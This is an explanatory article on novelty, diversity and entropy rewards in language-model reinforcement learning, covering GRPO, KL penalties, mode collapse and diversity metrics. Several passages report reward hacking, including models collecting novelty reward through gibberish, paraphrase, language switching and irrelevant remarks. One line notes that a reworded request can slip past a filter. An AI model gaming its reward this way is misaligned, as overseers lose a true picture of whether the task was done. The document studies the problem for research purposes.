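# Novelty and diversity rewards in language-model training and their degenerate outputs

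## What is a novelty or diversity reward for a language model?

A novelty or diversity reward is an extra score that developers give a language model during training for output that differs from its earlier output or from its other answers to the same request. Developers use these rewards because ordinary reward training tends to narrow a model to a few stock answers. The extra score may lead the model to find a second way to solve a problem. It may also lead the model to reword the old solution or write new nonsense, and many scoring methods give these outputs full marks too.

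### Training a model on its own answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and samples a token, which it appends before starting again. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue here, researchers call this distribution the *policy*, and they call an answer sampled from it during training a *rollout*. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, in the notation of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

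$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Because the token probabilities multiply, small differences in them become large differences in the probability of a whole answer. A model that gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 99% will write that exact answer more than a third of the time. At 90% per token, it will do so about once in 38,000 tries.

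The simplest control over this is temperature, a number $\tau$ by which the model divides every score before converting the scores to probabilities. With two candidate tokens whose scores differ by one, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at $\tau=0.5$, 73% at $\tau=1$ and 62% at $\tau=2$. Raising the temperature makes every choice of token more random, whether or not that is sensible. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that this does not systematically lead a model to differently structured solutions.

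Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and to imitate sample answers. During reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score is usually a single number, assigned once the answer is complete.

That number can come from a *learned reward model*, a second network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people (or an AI judge) would prefer. It can also be a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by, for example, comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running code against tests. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) rate learned reward models as expensive to build and moderately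 easy to game, and verifiable rewards as cheap and hard to game but uninformative about anything except success. The difference matters for novelty because a model trying new approaches in mathematics can still be checked against a fixed standard of correctness. No program can check whether a joke is funny, so the standard of quality there is a network's guess.

Most training recipes also include a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. The objective becomes

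$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the price, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as the reference model would make it adds about 2.3 to that average, before weighting by how often the policy gives it. The penalty exists to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out, and Pan and colleagues report that it does not fully stop reward hacking where developers keep it in.

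Much of the work in this field uses a training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Both right answers get the same advantage whether they use different methods or match word for word. The formula doesn't measure variety, so any pressure toward it has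 to come from an added term.

### Counting success over many tries

An average score conceals how widely a model's attempts range. Researchers therefore report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For each problem they sample $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

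before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten answers of which two are right, there are 252 ways to draw five, and 56 of them contain no right answer, so pass@5 is about 0.78 while pass@1 is 0.2.

A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@128 of 50%. A model that solves every problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@128 above 99%. In practice, training can raise pass@1 more than pass@128. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base with plain GRPO and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Average pass@1 rose from 14.3% to 23.4%, while average pass@128 rose only from 50.2% to 53.4%. This suggests that much of the gain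 was in reliability on problems the model could already solve within 128 tries before training. Pass@k is still an indirect sign of variety, because a model that solves every problem by the same method gets a perfect score.

### Three kinds of pressure toward variety

An **entropy bonus** pays for randomness. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

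$$\mathcal{H}=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)$$

where $s$ is the text so far and the sum runs over the vocabulary. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Developers multiply this quantity by a small coefficient and add it to the training objective. With too small a coefficient, Yang and colleagues write, the policy's entropy still collapses; with too large a one the output becomes excessively random. The formula contains nothing about meaning. An even choice between "so" and "hence" adds as much entropy as an even choice between starting with algebra and drawing a diagram.

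A **novelty reward** gives a model a bonus for output that differs from past output, and its effect depends on how the past is represented. In *ExTra* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, each prompt has a memory of earlier answers stored as *embeddings*. These are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A correct answer unlike anything in the memory gets a bonus. (The memory also holds the other answers in the current group, so ExTra is partly a diversity reward.) *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) instead uses a frozen earlier version of the model. It gives a bonus to correct answers that are improbable under the frozen model, judged by the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer. The paper freezes the comparison model because a current policy would keep shifting toward whatever the model already does well.

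A **diversity reward** pays for difference within a group of answers to one prompt. Li and colleagues define an answer's diversity as its average distance from the others:

$$\mathrm{Div}(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

The distance $d$ is 1 when a trained classifier judges that two answers differ in meaning and 0 when it judges them equivalent. In their illustration, a model writes four short jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from only two of the other three jokes and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all three others and have a diversity of 3/3. Their method, Darling, multiplies this diversity by a quality score during training, so a bad joke gets little reward even if it is distinctive.

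Developers reward novelty or diversity for a few reasons, and the most studied is exploration during training. A long chain of reasoning can go wrong in many places, so the chance of sampling a correct one falls steeply with length. If all eight rollouts fail in the same way, every reward is zero, so every advantage is also zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. A varied group of attempts is more likely to include a success to reinforce.

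In *red-teaming*, testers search for inputs that make a model behave badly so that developers can fix the faults. A novelty or diversity reward is meant to widen this search, because an automated tester that repeats one working attack ten thousand times has found only one fault.

Another reason to reward diversity is that people who use the models get the same answer every time. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for one shop to try first for a leather wallet. It answered "Amazon" in all four samples. After training with their diversity reward, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy. They count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, which seems generous, since both would lead a shopper to the same website. The new answers also gave several lines of reasons, although the prompt said the user did not need to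 hear the thought process.

### The noisy-TV problem

Yang and colleagues observe that every extra reward gives a model something new to exploit. The standard example of exploiting a novelty reward comes from research on "curious" agents in video games and mazes, and predates the use of such rewards in language models.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with a reward for surprise. A network predicted what each agent would see next, and the reward was the size of the prediction error. In one version, agents that never received the game's score as a reward still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games tested. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put new sights along the path to success, so seeking novelty in these games largely coincides with making progress.

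They then built a case where the two differ. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent received a reward only for reaching a distant goal. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. Next, the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. No amount of experience makes a random channel predictable, so changing the channel kept producing surprise, and therefore reward, indefinitely. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

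OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine and separates three sources of prediction error: the situation may be unfamiliar, the outcome may be random, or the predictor may lack the information or capacity to get it right. Only unfamiliarity should be rewarded. OpenAI therefore had the agent predict the deterministic output of a fixed network, and called the result immune to the noisy TV. But Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, list that method among those that need massive amounts of data before they reliably filter out noise, and they call robust exploration around a noisy TV an open problem. They propose rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions, so that static earns no reward because there is nothing in it to learn.

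A language model writing an answer has no surroundings that could contain a random object, as a maze can contain a television. Yang and colleagues point out that each new state is the old text plus the chosen token, and all the randomness lies in the policy. Any equivalent of the television's static therefore has to come from the model itself. Burda and colleagues had already identified this as the dangerous case, because an agent that is itself the source of randomness can collect reward without making any progress.

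Several kinds of output could be the text equivalent of static. Gibberish is the closest match, since a string of unrelated tokens is about as surprising as text can be, and Yang and colleagues warn that incoherent output can inflate novelty scores based on improbable tokens. Paraphrase changes the words but keeps the content. An answer in another language shares almost no word sequences with the English answers around it. Irrelevant additions, such as a remark on how hard the question is, make an answer different without changing its substance. A longer answer has more room for material that the others lack, which can raise its score if the score counts differences without dividing by the number of words. Li and colleagues saw language switching and remarks about a problem's difficulty when they rewarded a model on maths problems for four-word sequences not shared with other answers.

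The analogy with static is loose because static is unlearnable, while paraphrase is very learnable and language models are good at it. A remedy that screens out pure noise might therefore remove gibberish but not paraphrases.

### Cheap diversity and variety of substance

*Cheap diversity* is difference that raises the diversity score without adding a new idea, method or finding. *Variety of substance* is difference that does add one. Suppose a parent asks how to get a small boy to eat more vegetables, and a model gives these answers:

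- "Blend them into a pasta sauce he already likes."
- "Purée some carrots and hide the result in his favourite spaghetti topping."
- "Let him pick one at the shop and help you cook it."

No four-word sequence appears in more than one answer, so a reward for unshared four-word sequences gives all of them full marks. But the answers give the parent only two ideas, hiding the vegetables or involving the child. A classifier that grouped the answers by idea would give each of the hiding answers a diversity of 1/2 and the shopping answer a diversity of 1.

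A measure of variety in wording can miss a large loss of variety in meaning. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with plain GRPO, the number of answers with distinct meanings on a standard test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%.

What counts as a substantive difference depends on the task. For mathematics, *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts stylistic or lexical variation with a change of strategy, such as from an algebraic approach to a geometric one. Even in mathematics the two can be hard to tell apart, and Yang and colleagues caution that many superficially different outputs may follow the same reasoning path. In a story, a new premise counts for more than a new name for the hero. In red-teaming, what counts is a new kind of fault, which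 makes paraphrases hard to classify. If a filter blocks a request but lets a reworded version through, the rewording has exposed something about the filter, though perhaps nothing new about the model behind it.

Some prompts have only one correct answer. Spiders have eight legs, so a model rewarded for giving varied answers to "How many legs does a spider have?" can only vary the wording or get the number wrong.

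## Why does training for reward alone make a model repeat itself?

Most requests have more than one good answer, yet a model trained only for reward tends to settle on one of them. This is partly because the objective gives no extra reward for producing a second good answer, and a slightly better answer can take nearly all the probability. The rest of the cause is the training process, in which the model learns mostly from the answers it already gives often.

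### The best policy under the usual objective

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, define the distribution

$$G_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{\zeta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\zeta$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Some rearranging turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log\zeta-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|G_\beta)$$

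The term $\beta\log\zeta$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible policy is $G_\beta$ itself. In other words, take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and rescale. For any two answers the constant cancels:

$$\frac{G_\beta(y_1)}{G_\beta(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

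Suppose the reference model tells two jokes equally often, and a learned reward model scores one at 0.8 and the other at 0.7. At $\beta=0.01$, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the first joke by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the best policy almost never tells the second. A reward model's scores are estimates, and an error of 0.1 would have the same effect as a real difference in quality. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes $\beta=0.001$ as a common setting. At that value, the same gap multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$.

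Verifiable rewards produce ties instead, because they usually give every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose the reference model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 9% of the time and with a symmetry argument 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If we treat each method as a single answer, then at $\beta=0.01$ the best policy is almost never wrong, and it uses coordinates 90% of the time and symmetry 10%. Both methods are ten times as common as before, so the odds between them are still nine to one, as they are for every value of $\beta$.

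### Collapse by construction

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes from the training objective itself. They argue that even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation, training would often end at a policy dominated by one kind of answer, because that policy is the optimal solution. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), they add that this holds for any optimisation algorithm.

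The conclusion follows from the formula when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak, but "collapse" seems too strong a word when rewards are tied. The nine-to-one skew in the geometry example comes from the reference model, and the best policy leaves the variety among correct answers unchanged.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can still be as small as one in 22,000, and a training run that samples eight answers per prompt will almost never produce an answer that unlikely.

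GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Among the sampled answers that pass a quality threshold, it picks the one the reference model finds most probable, $z$, as an anchor. Each answer above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

In the geometry example, $\log 9$ is about 2.2, so at $\beta=0.01$ the symmetry argument gets a reward of 1.022 instead of 1. The extra 0.022 multiplies its odds by nine, which exactly cancels the nine-to-one odds against it in the reference model. Answers below the threshold keep their old reward, so rare nonsense gets no bonus.

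In the simplest test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either "1" or "2", with full reward for both. Under ordinary KL-penalised training, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one run. With MARA, many runs reached a nearly even split. Most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", which the untrained model already favoured, but apparently some settled on "2". A formula that preserves the untrained model's odds can't explain those runs, so something else in the training process must also affect the result.

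Results on open-ended requests were less clear. Qwen3-1.7B trained on chat prompts gave an average of 3.96 functionally distinct answers with GRPO and 4.14 with MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. A variant of MARA with a different KL penalty reached 4.62. Neither version of MARA improved on GRPO in diversity measured with embeddings, and both stayed below the untrained model. In one drug-design task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569), but no more when the count required larger structural differences (59 against 67).

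We should expect roughly this from the formula. MARA evens out the probabilities of individual outputs, and two wordings of the same proof count as two outputs. So a proof method that the model can word in a thousand ways would get far more total probability than one it can word in ten.

### Does the kind of KL penalty matter?

The standard penalty is a *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers and so penalizes it only slightly for abandoning old ones. If a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is $\log 2\approx0.69$. At $\beta=0.01$, this subtracts about 0.007 from the reward. A *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability for any of them approaches zero.

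Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that reverse KL speeds up the narrowing and that training with no penalty does not protect against it. They replace reverse KL with penalties such as forward KL and report higher pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and in writing database queries. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, which they argue reinforces the first high-reward answer that training finds. Their alternative to GRPO approximately minimises forward KL.

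GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. They derive the best policy under a forward penalty,

$$G_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward. Two equally rewarded answers again keep their old odds, so a forward penalty does nothing for the symmetry argument. For unequal rewards, however, the formula partly supports the other side. With the two jokes and $\beta=0.01$, it gives odds of about 20 to 1, where reverse KL gives 22,000 to 1.

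A forward penalty may also help during training in a way that is not visible from the best policy. Li et al. compute theirs on answers sampled from the initial model, so training keeps returning to answers that the current policy no longer gives, which they compare to rehearsal. Removing the penalty would make reward hacking more likely, so another method, *SAGE*, keeps it but reshapes the reference distribution.

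### How training widens a lead

The exact solution describes an end point that real runs may never reach. *DISA* (2026) notes that GRPO and its predecessor PPO follow the gradient of the reward and never explicitly target $G_\beta$. Many projects also set $\beta$ to zero. In the geometry example, every mixture of the two correct methods is then equally good, including either method alone, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. If one outcome receives a higher reward than another, then under the idealised dynamics in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) their log-odds move apart at a rate set by the reward difference.

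Training can reinforce only the answers the model samples. If the model samples eight answers per problem, a method it uses 9% of the time appears in 53% of these groups, while a method it uses 1% of the time appears in only 8%. Suppose a problem can be solved with coordinates or by symmetry. If a group contains correct solutions that use coordinates and none that use symmetry, the update makes coordinates more likely and other answers, including those that use symmetry, less likely.

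Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the average effect. In a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score $z_a$ for every choice $a$, one update changes the score by

$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. Coordinates and symmetry have the same advantage, but the score for coordinates rises nine times as fast because the model samples them nine times as often. The odds therefore move beyond nine to one, even though the best policy under the KL-penalised objective would hold them there. A real network shares its parameters across choices, so the formula is only a guide.

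*ENVS* (2026) points out that the effect compounds because each update samples from a policy that the previous update has already narrowed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recorded this in a search agent, a model trained to look things up. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and it stopped exploring.

### Which tokens narrow the policy

GRPO gives every token in an answer the advantage computed for the whole answer. Suppose the model has three candidates for the next token, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and it samples the most likely one. If the answer has an advantage of +1, the gradients on the three tokens' scores are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. If the advantage is −1, the signs flip, and the scores of the two less likely tokens rise. Since the model mostly samples likely tokens, training tends to concentrate the distribution when answers succeed and spread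 it when they fail.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems without a KL penalty. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantage. With ordinary GRPO it ended at 0.018, close to the positive-only run. Ordinary GRPO was also the most accurate of the three, averaging 45.0% on maths tests against 42.3% for positive-only and 42.7% for negative-only training.

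In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a narrower explanation. They blame overtraining on tokens in correct answers to which the model already gives a probability of at least 99%. In three Qwen3 models, entropy fell under normal training and rose when the researchers left those tokens out.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. Du and colleagues left out confident tokens only in correct answers, so confident tokens in wrong answers still received downward updates. This tilts training toward negative advantages, which raised entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiment too. Jin and colleagues also found that ignoring a small *random* subset of positive-advantage tokens raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.058. Confident tokens in correct answers may well matter because there are so many of them, but the gradient on each is tiny. For an advantage of +1, it is at most 0.01, compared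 with 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5.

### Entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, by default with no KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Across the runs they fitted the relation

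$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

where $R$ is now the score on test problems, $\mathcal H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero the score reaches $b-a$, which they interpret as a ceiling. For a run that starts at an entropy of 0.5, the relation implies that 84% of the possible gain is gone by the time entropy reaches 0.1. Using only the first 36 steps of training, they predicted the Qwen2.5 models' scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

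Their explanation for the fall is a covariance. For the simplified policy, the change in entropy after one update is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the choices a model already gives high probability also do better than average. In a competent model they usually do, especially on easy problems, and the measured covariance stayed positive throughout training. Entropy rises when training reinforces a rare choice that succeeds or discourages a likely choice that fails, and it falls when training discourages a rare choice that fails. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) similarly sorts updates by a token's probability and the direction of the change, and also finds two combinations that lower entropy and two that raise it.

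Positive advantages may not fully explain the loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues found that a token-level version of the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. A log-probability can't exceed zero and its average is usually close to zero, so a likely token in a correct answer can't have a value nearly that high. The extreme values probably belong to very unlikely tokens in wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that these tokens matter too. When they limited how much an update could lower their probabilities, entropy ended at 0.047 instead of 0.018.

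Later work supports the covariance explanation better than it supports the ceiling. *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning* (Lei and Baehr, 2026) also derives entropy change from a covariance between log-probabilities and score updates, though *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that the estimate does not apply when rewards are random. In support of the ceiling, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a GRPO run whose test score levelled off around step 175, about when its entropy ran out. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes training that avoided entropy collapse and still stalled later.

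Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test by holding entropy near its starting level with an adjustable bonus. Accuracy kept rising, so a model doesn't have to give up entropy to improve. But preserving entropy helped only slightly. Final entropy was 0.31, against 0.018 under ordinary GRPO, while average accuracy on maths tests was 45.4% against 45.0%. Cui and colleagues caution that their relation may not be universal, and they saw no link between performance and the entropy level their interventions produced. Accuracy and entropy both change fast early in training and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other.

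Entropy is a better guide to how much a model repeats its wording. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy had an average correlation of 0.88 with the variety of word sequences across answers. They measured diversity only through overlapping word sequences, so the correlation doesn't show whether the model also lost ways of solving problems. The model also became overconfident as entropy fell. Before training, it generally gave higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, which narrowed further when the researchers deliberately lowered entropy.

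### When a narrower distribution helps

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes. If it starts giving only its most common answer, it will always be right, which helps a user who asks once. On another question, it might give the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Giving only its most common answer would then make it always wrong, and asking again would no longer help.

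*Sharpening* makes a model's likely answers likelier without checking whether they are correct, and it seems to help often for the models and tests that researchers use. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that in models with three billion parameters, sharpening applied when the model answers could rival reward training on pass@1. However, reinforcement learning with sharpening as its only goal was highly unstable, so the result does not make correctness rewards redundant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also cites work in which training a model to lower its entropy improved performance.

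Jin and colleagues compared GRPO runs that made one or four updates for each batch of rollouts. The extra updates narrowed the policy, cutting final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Average single-attempt accuracy on maths tests rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.0%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell more, from 74.4% to 71.3%, which matters to someone who can check that many answers.

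On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same change involved no such trade-off. It raised accuracy from 7.9% to 12.4% and pass@64 from 33.5% to 34.6%, although the models had trained only on mathematics. During training, the correlation between entropy and accuracy on this test was −0.89. This may be because a single badly chosen token can make a program fail, so random variation at every step does more harm in code than in prose.

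## How is variety in text measured, and what does each measure miss?

Measurements of how much variety a model has lost depend on how researchers decide whether two answers differ. Many researchers count overlapping word sequences, as Jin and colleagues did. The main alternatives are comparing embeddings, counting answers that differ in meaning, and using a language model as a judge. These methods can give conflicting results for the same answers.

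### Counting word sequences

*Distinct-n* uses every run of $n$ consecutive words (an *n-gram*) in a set of answers:

$$\text{Distinct-}n=\frac{U}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of n-grams and $U$ is the number of different ones. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, of which three are different, so Distinct-2 is 75%.

Longer answers tend to score lower because they have more chances to repeat ordinary phrases such as "one of the". *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses a version with a correction for length, which replaces $C$ with the number of different n-grams we would expect from $C$ random draws:

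$$\text{EAD-}n=\frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

For sequences of $n$ words, $V$ is the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two-word sequences, $V$ is ten billion, and 5,000 random draws would give 4,999.999 different sequences on average. So the correction has almost no effect for sequences of two or more words.

*Self-BLEU* measures overlap between answers. BLEU is a score from machine translation, roughly the share of a text's short word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats the other answers as the references and averages over all $k$ answers:

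$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

High overlap means low variety, so researchers often report one minus this number.

Neither measure can detect that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Li and colleagues tested models on NoveltyBench, which asks for ten answers to each open-ended prompt. Because Distinct-4 misses this repetition, it fell by only about one percentage point when GRPO cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 while Distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6%, so anyone who looked only at word sequences would conclude that GRPO had made this model more varied.

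Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested measures on sets whose variety they had altered on purpose. The task was to write four sentences that each use the same few given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". They replaced some sentences with paraphrases, asked a model for grammatical nonsense, or shuffled the words of every sentence. For sets that started from GPT-4-turbo's sentences, the average scores out of 100 were:

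| Measure | Ordinary sentences | Three wordings of one sentence, plus another | Nonsense | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-4 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 99.9 |
| One minus Self-BLEU (up to three words) | 79.5 | 63.3 | 81.0 | 96.8 |
| Average cosine distance | 26.8 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 27.6 |

Distinct-4 barely changes when half the content is removed, and it gives shuffled words a nearly perfect score. Self-BLEU does better on paraphrases on average, but it can still be wrong in individual cases. In one example, a set that has the couple walk the dog in the park four times, with the phrases rearranged, scores as more diverse (0.593) than a set in which the couple once leaves the dog at home (0.486).

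The embedding measure in the last row changes most under paraphrase in relative terms and barely changes under shuffling. However, it gives its highest score to nonsense. That score may be correct, since four absurd scenes can differ in meaning, but it shows that a measure of difference can't also serve as a measure of quality.

### Measuring distance between embeddings

To compare embeddings, researchers usually scale each answer's vector $e_i$ to length one. The dot product $e_i\cdot e_j$, or *cosine similarity*, is then 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The usual score for a set of answers is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

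$$\bar d=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-e_i\cdot e_j\big)$$

This average can rank two ideas above four. Suppose two answers have the vector $e$ and two have the opposite vector, $-e$. Of the six pairs, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 2, so the average is 8/6, or about 1.33. If the four vectors are all perpendicular to each other instead, every pair has a distance of 1, and so does the average. A little algebra shows why:

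$$\bar d=\frac{k^2-\lVert e_1+\dots+e_k\rVert^2}{k(k-1)}$$

The score depends only on the length of the vectors' sum, so it is highest whenever the vectors cancel out, whether they point in two directions or many.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a determinant instead. They build a matrix $L$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $e_i\cdot e_j$. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. If two answers have the same embedding, the box is flat and the determinant is zero. They use this score in training (their method is called DQO) and take its logarithm, which would then be minus infinity. They therefore add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

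$$\det(L+I)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1+\lambda_i)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. For the two opposite pairs they are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which gives 5. For the four perpendicular vectors they are all 1, which gives $2^4=16$, so the set with four ideas now scores higher.

The *Vendi Score* uses the same eigenvalues. It divides each by $k$, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

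$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\tfrac{\lambda_i}{k}\log\tfrac{\lambda_i}{k}\Big)$$

The result reads as an effective number of different answers. Here are all three measures on some simple sets:

| Four answers | Average cosine distance | $\det(L+I)$ | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical vectors | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Two pairs, pointing in opposite directions | 1.33 | 5 | 1 |
| Two pairs, at right angles | 0.67 | 9 | 2 |
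| Four vectors, all at right angles | 1.00 | 16 | 4 |

The determinant and the Vendi Score also give four copies of one answer the same score as four answers whose embeddings point two in one direction and two in the opposite direction. This probably matters little in practice, since answers to the same prompt share a topic and their embeddings rarely point in opposite directions.

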